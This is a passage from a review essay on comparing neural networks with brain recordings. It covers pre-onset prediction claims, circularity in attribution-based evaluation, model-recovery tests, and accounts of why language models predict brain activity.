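Goldstein and colleagues recorded ECoG from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They used regression to predict brain activity from each word's static GloVe vector, at many moments before and after the word began. The vectors predicted activity significantly above chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. With GPT-2's contextual vectors, this extended to 4 seconds. The early predictions of brain activity were also better for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. The team concluded that the patients' brains were representing the next word in advance.

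Neighbouring words are related. "Sherlock" often comes before "Holmes", so a regression on the vector for "Holmes" can learn to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which occurs before "Holmes" begins. Suppose some feature of a word correlates at 0.3 with the brain's response to that word, and at 0.4 with the same feature of the next word. If nothing else connects them, the next word's feature will correlate at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 with the earlier response, even if the listener isn't predicting the next word.

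Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* by running the same analysis on things that cannot predict. They replaced the brain recording first with the vectors of the words in the story, and then with nine numbers describing each word's sound. Both signs of prediction appeared in both cases. A word's vector predicted the vectors and sounds of the words before it, and did so better when the word was easy to guess from its context. The team found the same in the original podcast. These signs cannot by themselves show that a brain predicts upcoming words, because they also appear in the sound of a podcast, which does not predict anything.

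Goldstein and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In one control, they removed from each word's vector the information it shared with the previous word's vector. In another, they gave each word a random vector, so related words no longer had similar vectors, and deleted repeated pairs of words. They could still predict brain activity before the word began, which they took as support for their conclusion. But Schönmann and colleagues found that the early predictions of the speech sounds also survived these controls.

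The corrections fail because a corrected vector still identifies its word. We can remove everything that the vector for "Holmes" shares with the vector for "Sherlock", but the sound before "Holmes" is still usually "Sherlock", and the regression can relearn that pairing from the recordings. Deleting repeated pairs removes this example but leaves looser patterns, such as nouns following articles.

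Leakage from shuffled splits is a separate problem and doesn't explain the result. Nastase, who also co-authored the podcast study, notes that it used contiguous splits.

In the podcast study, Goldstein and colleagues also found that when GPT-2 guessed the next word wrongly, brain activity before the word matched the wrong guess, and it matched the actual word only afterwards. They thought that this clearly separated prediction from comprehension. However, GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess will usually be closely related to them. A brain that merely retained those words might match the guess as well. Running the same test on the speech sounds would show whether retaining the preceding words is enough to explain the findings.

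The team also found that the vectors of the previous and upcoming words together predicted the early activity better than the previous word's vector alone. But they used random vectors, and a random vector for one word contains no information about the words before it. The upcoming word could improve the prediction by providing information about those earlier words.

A similar test with richer vectors gave a different result. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) used the podcast recordings and MEG recordings of people listening to stories, about ten hours per person. They represented the current word by its GPT-2 vector, which also carries information about earlier words. Adding the next word's vector improved the predictions of brain activity only about 250 milliseconds after the next word began. If the brain had represented that word in advance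 in a form that a weighted sum could extract, the improvement should have come earlier.

Azizpour and colleagues also fitted a regression to brain activity about 300 milliseconds after each word began and applied it to the activity before the word. If the brain activates its normal representation of a word early, the same weights should work at both times. The weights worked only in a narrow window just before the word, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early effect. In the published reviews of *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, a referee objected that the brain might represent an expected word more abstractly than a word already heard. The team agreed that this test rules out only early activation of the same neural code, but cited their test with the next word's vector as evidence against other forms of prediction.

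Schönmann and colleagues still accept that listeners predict, because reading times and the brain's responses after a word depend on how predictable the word was. One referee asked whether prediction is simply learning the regularities of language. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a system can contain these regularities passively, as a sound recording does, without generating any expectation. They propose that early brain activity should count as evidence for prediction only if the next word predicts that activity better than it predicts a passive control, such as the speech sounds.

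This test is a sensible safeguard, but a brain that does predict could easily fail it. Researchers can measure the sounds almost without noise, while brain recordings are very noisy, so a lower score for the brain may only reflect the noise. The more promising suggestion is to use stimuli in which the words before a predictable word give the regression no such advantage. One of the MEG data sets, which used computer-generated speech, came close to this by accident. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain recordings and the sounds, as we would expect if the stimuli had caused it elsewhere, although the sound measurements for these stories were also poorer.

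In *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim with much more data, about 100 hours of free conversation recorded from four patients. When the patients listened, activity before a word again matched probable words better than improbable ones, mainly in a frontal language area. When they spoke, the pattern reversed, with 110 of 123 electrodes matching improbable words better and only 4 matching probable words better.

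Links between neighbouring words would normally favour probable words, so something else must be contributing to the reversal when people speak, perhaps the planning of the word. But speakers also paused 100 to 150 milliseconds longer before improbable words, so the recordings just before those words contain less of the previous word. Evidence that speakers plan their words would also not show that listeners predict them. The new controls account for word frequency and class but not for the links between neighbouring words, so the result for listeners has the same weakness as before.

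Commenting on the dispute in *Language Models*, Antonello (2026) concludes that encoding studies are correlational and need support from causal experiments. The dispute is only about brain activity before a word. The section "Why networks predict brain activity" covers other evidence for and against the broader theory that brain scores reflect prediction.

### When network and brain vouch for each other

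Suppose one team finds that the ninth layer of a network predicts activity in a brain area well. The layer seems to combine words into phrases, so the team concludes that the brain area does this too. A second team, trying to find out what the ninth layer does, reads that it matches a brain area that combines words into phrases, and takes this as confirmation that the layer does the same. Each claim now appears to have support, but both depend on the original guess about the layer.

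This can also happen with methods for interpreting networks. *Attribution methods* score how much each earlier word influenced a language model's prediction of the next word. One of them, erasure, removes a word and measures how much the model's output changes. Another, gradient norm, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector. The methods often disagree, and it is hard to tell which is right.

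In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) used such scores instead of activations to predict fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to stories. They computed the scores by applying four attribution methods to three language models. The scores predicted activity across much of the language network, reaching about 60% of the noise ceiling in and around the auditory cortex. Gradient norm and a related method predicted activity better than erasure. The researchers took this match as evidence that brains and language models weigh earlier words in a similar way, and proposed it as an "objective" way to evaluate attribution methods.

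This one match can't support both conclusions. We can learn from the scores how the brain weighs words only if we already trust that they correctly describe how the network weighs them. But using the match to decide which scores to trust requires already knowing that the brain and the network weigh words alike.

An attribution method could also predict the brain well for reasons unrelated to the network's decisions. If a faulty method simply gave longer words higher scores, it would probably predict activity in the auditory cortex, because longer words contain more sound. The actual scores may have some of this bias, because the team added up the scores of all the pieces into which a model splits a word, so long and rare words will tend to get higher totals. Their ranking also shows how judging methods by brain prediction could mislead. Erasure at least changes the input and observes the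 effect, although a text with a missing word may be unlike anything in the model's training data. It would be odd to prefer another method as a description of the network because its scores fit the auditory cortex better.

Some of the supporting evidence is less independent than it looks. Rahimi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 across GPT-2's layers between how many voxels a layer predicted best and how many words it influenced most, but both counts come from the same attribution scores. They chose the three language models partly because earlier studies had found that these models matched the brain. They also based the amount of context in the analysis on evidence that researchers can decode upcoming words from brain activity up to a second in advance, a kind of evidence that Schönmann and colleagues dispute.

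Scientists often have to develop a theory and an instrument together, and this need not be a fallacy. Early users of thermometers couldn't directly check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, because that would have required a thermometer. They made progress by comparing thermometers that contained different substances to see which kinds gave consistent readings. The instruments sometimes disagreed, which gave users a reason to correct them.

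Using a network to interpret a brain and the brain to interpret the network is reasonable under similar conditions. The match must be able to fail, and at least one of the two interpretations needs independent support. Part of the attribution study meets these conditions. Scores from GPT-2's early layers best predicted the auditory cortex, while those from later layers best predicted areas further along in language processing. We know from other research that the auditory cortex processes sound, so the order could have come out wrong. This result somewhat supports the idea that the layers and the brain areas follow a similar sequence, but it doesn't establish which attribution method describes the network correctly.

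To test an explanation method, researchers could build a small network that follows a rule they chose, such as answering according to the third word of a sentence, and check whether the method gives that word the highest score. They could also test whether the explanations help people predict what a network will do. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that explanations that match brain data better may be easier for people to understand, and they recommend comparing brain-based and behavioural evaluation. If the two kinds of evaluation agreed across many methods, a brain match would be more useful as a check. The reasoning is harder to untangle when researchers adjust a network to fit brain data, which the section "What experiments that intervene add" discusses.

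### A common source

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text reflects how people think. For example, people mention doctors and nurses together because they associate them, and they put words in an order that others can follow. A network that learns to continue such text will pick up many of the same associations, whatever its internal workings. We would therefore expect some similarity between a language model and a brain even if they shared no mechanism.

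People's guesses about the next word resemble GPT-2's. Goldstein and colleagues asked 50 people to guess every word of the podcast from the ten words before it. How often people guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. The most common human guess matched GPT-2's top guess for 49.1% of the words, including some that both got wrong. GPT-2 was trained to predict what people would write next, so this agreement is not a surprising discovery about the brain.

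Much simpler systems also benefit from text. GloVe vectors are computed from counts of which words occur near each other, without processing sentences. Yet they predict brain responses to language fairly well, and hardly anyone would infer from this that the brain consults a table of word counts. If the likeness comes from the text, we would also expect networks trained on proteins to predict almost nothing, as Parra found.

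A match can be real even when it has a common source. That source may explain why the two systems share information, since both do contain information about which words belong together. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone cites the match as evidence of shared computation, because the training data would have produced some match even between systems that compute in quite different ways.

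To find evidence of shared computation, researchers need to keep the source the same and change the mechanism. They could train several kinds of network on identical text and check whether one predicts brain activity better than the others. The text alone could not explain such a difference, although other properties of the networks, such as their effective dimensionality, still could.

Another option is to look for similarities that a network would be unlikely to learn from text, such as the time course of the brain's response within a single word. This doesn't fully rule out learning from text. For example, people's limited memory affects how they build sentences, so a network could learn some effects of that limit from their writing without having it.

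## Whether the methods can recognise the right model

Comparing networks with different mechanisms is only useful if the right network would get the highest score. Researchers can't check this on a brain, because nobody knows which model is right, but they can check it on a network they know. In this test, called *model recovery*, they treat the known network's responses as brain data and run the usual comparison with that network among the candidates. If another candidate scores higher, the method is unlikely to be reliable for brains, where the data are worse and the right model is probably not among the candidates.

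### Recovery without noise

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran the first large test of this kind. They used six vision networks:

- three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters all over an image
- CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections
- a vision transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the image
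- MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers

Each network in turn stood in for the brain. The candidate with the same architecture had usually been trained from different random starting weights, but for MLP-Mixer it was an exact copy of the network standing in for the brain.

The conditions were much better than in any real experiment. The networks saw 3,200 object images from a monkey study, and the team recorded 3,000 units per layer without noise. The team estimates that monkey recordings cover the brain about as well as 1 to 200 units would cover a layer.

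With linear regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored higher. Some layers of ResNet18 best matched CORnet-S, which is recurrent, so a neuroscientist with these data would have inferred recurrent connections that ResNet18 does not have. This mistake is realistic, because Han and colleagues cite an earlier study that argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted it better.

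CKA, which compares geometries without fitting weights, always ranked the right architecture first. The margin was sometimes small, even for the exact copy of MLP-Mixer, but it grew when the team included every unit in the layer.

The choice of images also mattered. The team measured how far the right architecture stood out with an index,

(s − m) / (s + m)

where s is its score and m is the average score of the others. With s = 0.8 and m = 0.6, the index is about 0.14. It was lower for images of texture and noise than for objects or natural photographs, even in early layers. At the time, the Brain-Score leaderboard was using texture and noise images to compare models of V1 and V2.

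Real candidates will differ from the brain in many details, so it may matter more whether the best-scoring ones at least share its main design. To test this, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, none of which was among the candidates. Scores varied widely within each group. With both regression and CKA, every target had at least one layer for which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the deeper of the two convolutional targets, this was true of 6 layers with regression and 7 with CKA.

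They also scored 15 networks on real monkey recordings. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT, although the networks included both convolutional networks and transformers. For V1, however, networks with a first stage designed to mimic known properties of V1 scored significantly higher.

These architectures may all be equally good models of the higher areas, or the scores may not distinguish between them. The recovery results make the second explanation quite plausible. AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. This comparison is rough, since neurons and artificial units may not be equally easy to predict, but it suggests that some scores are already about as high as the right architecture would get. IT scores can also change a lot when a network's behaviour doesn't, as in the Hessian null space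 study. A small lead on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence for an architecture.

### Regression or RSA

CKA did better than regression in these tests, but this doesn't mean comparing geometries is always better. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated noisy responses to 200 stimuli from a model with 20 features. They compared this model with a rival in which they had replaced five features. Guessing would pick the right model half the time.

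When the response was a weighted sum of the features, regression picked the right model in 94.2% of 1,000 simulations. RSA did so in 85.3% or 91.6%, depending on the type of correlation used to compare the distances. When the response depended on the geometry of the stimuli through an S-shaped curve, RSA with correlation distance was right about 99% of the time and regression 95.9%, but RSA with Euclidean distance and Pearson's correlation was right only 83.4% of the time. To choose the best method, a researcher would have to know how the brain produces its responses, which is usually part of what the experiment is meant to find out.

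Irrelevant features can also cause errors. In the weighted-sum case, half of the features had no effect on the response. Making these features more strongly correlated with one another lowered RSA's accuracy from 91.6% to 76.1% but hardly affected regression. Both methods were much less accurate when the rival was more similar to the true model. When only one feature was replaced, regression chose the true model 69% to 76% of the time.

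Gao and colleagues also used simulated fMRI data to test the compromise of reweighting features before applying RSA. Reweighting brought both the true model and its rival closer to the data, but it did not consistently improve the choice between them.

### Twenty models and millions of judgments

The most thorough test with realistic noise uses human behaviour instead of brain recordings. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgments from a public dataset. For each judgment, a person saw three photographs of objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

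For each network, they took the activations X of the final layer and fitted a square table of weights W, so that XW could rescale and mix the features freely. The similarity S of two images is the dot product of their rows in XW. For images a, b and c, the model's probability of choosing a as the odd one out is

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

so a is the likely choice when b and c are similar. The number T sets how random the choices are. If S_bc is 2 and the other two similarities are 1, the probability of choosing a is 58% with T = 1 and 79% with T = 0.5.

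People often disagree in this task. When 30 participants judged the same 1,000 sets of three images, a participant's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan adjusted T for each network until its simulated choices were about as noisy as the human ones.

They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments and discarded its fitted weights. All 20 networks, including the generating one, started again from their original activations, learned new weights from these judgments, and predicted judgments about images left out of the fit. Recovery succeeded if the generating network predicted best. The team did this for every network with 30 random samples of stimuli, giving 600 simulations for each of 18 data sizes.

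Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. With a few thousand judgments, the analyses identified it less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, less than 50%. The success rate levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million judgments, although the right network was among the candidates and every analysis used held-out images.

Reducing every network to its 500 largest principal components gave each the same number of weights to fit, but did not improve recovery. The extra weights fitted for networks with larger final layers therefore do not seem to explain the errors. Adding ten more networks lowered recovery to about 70%.

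Some errors confused networks of different kinds. In the larger set, the winner had the right type of training (supervised, unsupervised or matching images with text) only 73.7% of the time, and the right architecture (convolutional or transformer) about as often. The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of CLIP trained to match images with captions, often won on data that other networks had generated. Four of the original 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own data.

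### How a network can lose on its own data

The shape-and-colour example from the section on RSA helps to explain how a network could be worse than a rival at predicting data it generated itself. Suppose people care equally about shape and colour. Network A represents shape ten times as strongly as colour, and network C represents both equally. When we fit both to human judgments, the weights enlarge colour in A and leave C unchanged, so the two networks then make the same choices.

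Suppose the fitted A generates artificial judgments, and both networks start again from their original activations. C predicts these judgments well from the start. A has to relearn the tenfold correction from noisy choices, and the fitting penalty discourages any change beyond rescaling all features together. With limited data, A will probably not correct colour enough, so C will predict the judgments better, although the two would predict equally well with unlimited data.

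The first cause Avitan and Golan identified fits this account. They analysed how much better the network that generated the data predicted it than each rival did. This advantage was smaller if fitting the generating network to human judgments had changed its geometry a lot, and larger if fitting had changed the rival's geometry a lot. Networks that already resembled human judgments needed little correction and also predicted other networks' data well.

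The second factor was the effective dimensionality of the fitted network that generated the data. Networks whose activations varied in many independent directions were harder to recover, perhaps because a geometry with more dimensions takes more data to relearn, though the analysis shows only an association. This finding is about the dimensionality of the system under study, whereas the earlier concern was that a high-dimensional candidate model is more likely to predict a brain well.

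Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility in the fit: no fitting, one weight per feature, a mixture of all features into ten dimensions, and the full table of weights. Each increase in flexibility improved predictions of human judgments but made the generating network harder to identify, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the analysis that is worst at identifying the model. With full flexibility, several networks came close to the human noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

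These percentages may not carry over to brain recordings, as Avitan and Golan acknowledge. A scanner provides thousands of continuous measurements per image, while a judgment is one of three choices, so recovery could be easier or harder. Recovery also depends on the set of candidates. Even if a method passed such tests, the true model is not on the list in a real study, so the best candidate might be right in one respect and wrong in most others.

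### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that researchers can achieve both prediction and identification. They recommend mapping networks to brains with the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's brain to another's as accurately as possible. A stricter set would be less accurate even between two real brains, and a looser one would allow differences between network and brain that don't exist between real brains.

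The test for each type of mapping was whether it gave high similarity for the same area in different individuals and low similarity for different areas. A very strict method that pairs individual units did poorly because it could not match even the same area across individuals. In simulated networks, the best method undid the units' final nonlinear function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the function. In human fMRI data, ordinary ridge regression did best.

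They also recommend running the regression in both directions, as we would with two brains. When they predicted the brain from several networks, a network whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex scored about the same as networks without this layout. When they predicted the networks' units from the brain, the scores differed strongly, and the network with the layout scored best. The earlier caution about unrecorded neurons applies here too, and the team plans to study it.

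Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about flexibility. They measured how well each method separated families of vision networks, using the gap between the average similarity within families and between them, divided by the typical spread:

| Method | What it allows | Separation |
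|---|---|---|
| RSA | No fitting | 3.95 |
| CKA | No fitting | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairing of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Any weighted sum | 2.09 |

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern for human brain areas, using the same fMRI dataset as Thobani and colleagues. The two studies scored separation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues also used regression without a penalty, which can easily overfit with many voxels and only 1,000 images, while Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression. The poor result for regression may therefore partly reflect how Wu and colleagues fitted it.

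Neither result settles the problem Avitan and Golan raised. V1 and a high-level visual area respond very differently to photographs, so a method could easily distinguish them and still fail to distinguish two networks fitted to the same area.

### Using other brains as the standard

A noise ceiling measures how much of a recording is repeatable, but not how similar two brains are. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose using the similarity between brains as the standard for a successful model. Researchers choose a measure of distance and compute it between every pair of individuals, then between the model and each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism would also have to match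 its behaviour.

The test would rule out any model that is clearly further from brains than brains are from one another. Feather and colleagues report such gaps in monkey frontal cortex and in the human auditory system. But networks come close to passing on some common datasets, where their predictions for monkey IT and mouse visual cortex reach about 90% of the level achieved by predicting one animal's brain from another's. Feather and colleagues recommend running new, harder experiments instead of pursuing small gains on these datasets.

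The test misses any difference that the chosen distance doesn't measure. If that distance is the error of a linear regression, a network that mixes its features in a very unbrainlike way could still pass. Differences are also easy to miss with few animals. Three monkeys provide only three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. A two-sided rank test on three numbers against three can't reach the usual 5% significance level however bad the model is, so only the second condition could reject it. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test too lenient, and they recommend checking how the similarity between brains changes with more neurons and stimuli.

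*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) shows how lenient these methods can be. It compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings of 10 people watching three-second videos. With linear regression, the best networks predicted activity in almost every visual area at least as well as another person's brain did. A network can predict brain activity better than another brain does partly because its activations contain no measurement noise. With RSA, the networks reached this level less clearly. For most areas, several very different networks also scored within the best network's margin of error across participants.

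To separate them, the team added a requirement on how areas relate. V1 in one person predicts another person's V1 well, their V2 somewhat less well, and distant areas worse. The list of these scores is V1's *alignment pattern*. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce a similar list, and the team measures the similarity by correlating the two lists.

In an invented example, both networks have the same score for V1:

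| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Network P | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| Network Q | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

Network Q predicts every area well, including MT, which responds to motion. Its layer probably contains varied enough features for the regression to fit almost any area's responses, so its high score for V1 is not a sign that it resembles V1 in particular.

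In the real data, the patterns were consistent across people and different for each area. For six areas, they also resembled the physical wiring between areas more than chance would predict. This wiring was measured with brain scans of 1,065 other people. No network reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA networks, which learn to predict missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns of most areas poorly. Requiring both a top score and a top pattern match left far fewer candidates for most areas.

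This rules out general-purpose predictors like Q, but not every wrong model. If neighbouring areas share a confound in the stimuli, a network that relies on the confound could reproduce their pattern too. Having fewer candidates also doesn't guarantee that the right one remains. A recovery test could check whether it does by treating the layers of a known network as brain areas. The comparison between people at least shows that real brains can pass, which was not the case for the podcast data in L-PACT.

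Comparisons between brains can also show which part of a response a network misses. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* reports that other people's brains recovered 96% of the most reproducible dimension of a person's visual response, and a weighted average of 87% across the top ten. Trained networks recovered more of the first dimension than untrained ones, and the difference was somewhat larger when the analysis included more dimensions. These comparisons could help researchers choose between networks with equal scores, although the dimensions don't yet have a clear meaning.

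### Prediction without identification

A score that can't identify the mechanism may still be useful. The conference abstract of *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes models for understanding the visual system from models for applications such as digital twins (computer stand-ins for a particular brain), for which good prediction may be enough. Feather and colleagues also mention brain–computer interfaces and the design of images that strongly activate chosen neurons. An engineer who needs accurate predictions for one patient has little reason to care whether other networks predict equally well.

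But the engineer does need predictions that hold where the device will be used. Networks that agree on photographs of everyday objects may disagree about drawings, unusual lighting or images designed to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. Equal scores on the photographs don't show which network to trust on these other images.

Those disagreements are also the best way to find out which network is closer to the brain. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli for which the candidates make different predictions. In a simple example from Han and colleagues, distant parts of an image should not influence each other's processing in a network with only local connections, but they can in a densely connected one. An experimenter could change one part of an image and check whether the response to a distant part changes. Such a result could rule out a class of architectures that had the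 same average score on thousands of ordinary photographs.

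## Why networks predict brain activity

Part of the match between networks and brains remains after the controls described so far. Researchers disagree about what in the networks' activations accounts for it and how it got there.

Many proposed explanations of why networks predict brain activity address either what the activations contain or where those contents came from, but not both. Word meaning is an answer to the first question and training on next-word prediction is an answer to the second, so both could easily be right.

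### Prediction or general features

According to the theory of *predictive coding*, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next and learns from its errors. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word, so perhaps it matches the brain because the two learned language in the same way. This would explain why networks that predict words better tend to have higher brain scores, as Schrimpf and colleagues reported. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) provides another kind of evidence. Adding information about upcoming words to a language model's activations improved predictions of fMRI responses in 304 people who listened to short stories.

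Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that this reasoning runs in the wrong direction. If the brain represents a feature, a model with that feature should fit the brain better, other things being equal. But a model that fits well may have many abilities, and the fit doesn't show that the brain shares any particular one.

To illustrate this, they took 97 sets of features from 14 sources, including word vectors, GPT-2, translation networks and tools that label parts of speech. They used each set to predict fMRI responses from five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. A set's brain score correlated at 0.85 with how well the set predicted the next word. It also correlated at 0.86 with how general the set was, meaning how well it predicted the other 96 sets. (To keep large networks from winning by size alone, they first compressed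 the relevant information in each set into 20 numbers.)

In a third, deliberately absurd comparison, brain scores correlated at 0.78 with how well a set predicted the activations of a network that translates English into German. By the same reasoning, the listeners' brains would be built for translating into German, which none of them spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth think all three correlations arise because some features of language are useful for many tasks, and predicting the next word is one good way to discover them.

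These correlations don't show that generality is the better explanation, since 0.85 and 0.86 are not significantly different. Most of the 97 sets also seem to be layers of a few networks, so a set could look general mainly because it resembles other language models.

Comparing the layers of one network is more informative. GPT-2's last layer is the best at predicting the next word. If the brain represents its own prediction of the next word, the last layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers don't. But brain scores peaked at 60–80% of the network's depth and then fell sharply. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, variance partitioning showed that the ninth layer explained some brain activity that the last layer didn't, but the last layer explained nothing significant beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex.

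This is good evidence that fMRI responses don't contain next-word guesses in the form GPT-2 produces. It is much weaker evidence against a shared objective. Training on next-word prediction also shapes GPT-2's middle layers, so a brain that learned the same way might well resemble those layers most. The brain might also predict ideas instead of words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but they want its supporters to say what observation would count against it. They also stress that their results are not evidence against predictive coding, only against using brain scores to support it.

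They also don't accept the improvement from upcoming words as proof of prediction, because information about the next word may help the regression for other reasons. The statistics of language can produce signs of prediction even in a sound recording, as the section "When the reasoning is circular" describes. Antonello (2026) raises the same concern about the brain in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*

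### Word meaning and word order

"General features" is a vague answer unless we know which features matter. Kauf and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* by altering sentences from the passage data in the 2021 language study. They fitted the regression to predict the brain's response to each original sentence from GPT2-XL's activations for that sentence. They then tested how well the activations for an altered version predicted the same response. If an alteration removes something that the match depends on, the score should fall.

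| What the network received | Brain score |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The sentence with two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.28 |
| All the words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 |
| A sentence from another passage on the same topic, in most cases | 0.11 |
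| Only the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |
| A random sentence from the experiment | 0.01 |

Reversing the sentence lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing the content words lowered it by 83%. The pattern was similar when the team also fitted the regression to altered sentences, so unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the drops. They conclude that the match depends mainly on what the words mean and much less on syntax.

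However, the team split the data as Schrimpf and colleagues had, which lets information leak between sentences of the same passage. Content words usually identify the passage and function words don't, so leakage alone would produce part of this pattern. It would also help to explain why another sentence from the same passage did as well as a paraphrase. (In that condition, about half of the sentences also kept their own activations for technical reasons, but the main pattern held when the team reduced this to 17%.)

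The re-analysis by Feghhi and colleagues provides better evidence for the same conclusion, since word vectors added far more to the baseline than sentence structure did. So word meaning probably matters most in these data, but the recordings are too few and the passages too short to say much about syntax in general.

The experiment doesn't separate word meaning from prediction either, because alterations that made the text more surprising to GPT2-XL also tended to lower the brain score more.

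### Abstraction in the middle layers

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) proposes a more specific reason why middle layers predict brain activity best. It suggests that a language model first builds a rich description of the text's meaning, then narrows it down in later layers to a guess about the next word. On this account, the middle layers resemble the brain most because their description is richest.

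They measure this richness by *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the activations can vary locally. Intrinsic dimension differs from effective dimensionality. A long wire coiled in a box spreads out in three directions, so its effective dimensionality may be close to 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because an ant on the wire can only walk forwards or backwards. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from 10,000 random snippets of ordinary text rather than from the stories in the experiment, because they wanted to describe what the layer does in general.

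For comparison, they measured each layer's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next word. In base 2, a probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3. If next-word prediction causes the match with brain activity, layers with lower surprisal should have higher brain scores.

The brain data were fMRI from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and ECoG from nine patients who heard a 30-minute podcast. In six language models, surprisal fell steadily to the last layer, but brain scores peaked 40–70% of the way through. Across the layers of these models, brain scores had a rank correlation with intrinsic dimension of 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG, compared with −0.63 and −0.31 for surprisal. In the two larger OPT models, however, surprisal tracked brain scores about as well as intrinsic dimension did on the fMRI data.

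Two curves that rise and then fall will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the layer profiles alone are weak evidence of a link. The team therefore tracked one model, Pythia-6.9B, during training. Intrinsic dimension and fMRI scores grew together, with a correlation of 0.96 over layers and stages of training. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension also changed during training and settled at layer 13, where the fMRI score peaked too.

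To check whether high dimensionality alone could produce these scores, the team gave each word a random vector and expanded these vectors into random features with an intrinsic dimension as high as a language model's. The fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of the trained models scored above 0.1. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the trained models' scores, which also depend on what their features represent.

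The causal evidence is less direct. When the team adjusted a speech network to predict fMRI responses better, its intrinsic dimension rose and it represented meaning better. This shows that making a network more like the brain can make it more abstract. To show that abstraction causes the match, they would have to make a network more abstract and see whether it then predicts brain responses better. They acknowledge that their causal account is incomplete.

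### The same question in three languages

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, could not reproduce this pattern. They used fMRI from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Their main network, multilingual BERT, learns to fill in missing words. It predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages. The researchers report that the middle layers predicted brain activity best, but surprisal was lowest in the last layer and intrinsic dimension peaked in the tenth of 12, so neither measure matched how brain scores varied across layers.

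The match between networks and brain activity seems to depend mainly on word meanings, which persist from layer to layer while other properties change. In most brain regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted brain activity, although their activations changed considerably with depth. Static word vectors did as well as BERT's last layer or better. Context still added something, because in 46 of 416 regions the last layer explained some variance that BERT's own input vectors did not, and the reverse was true in none.

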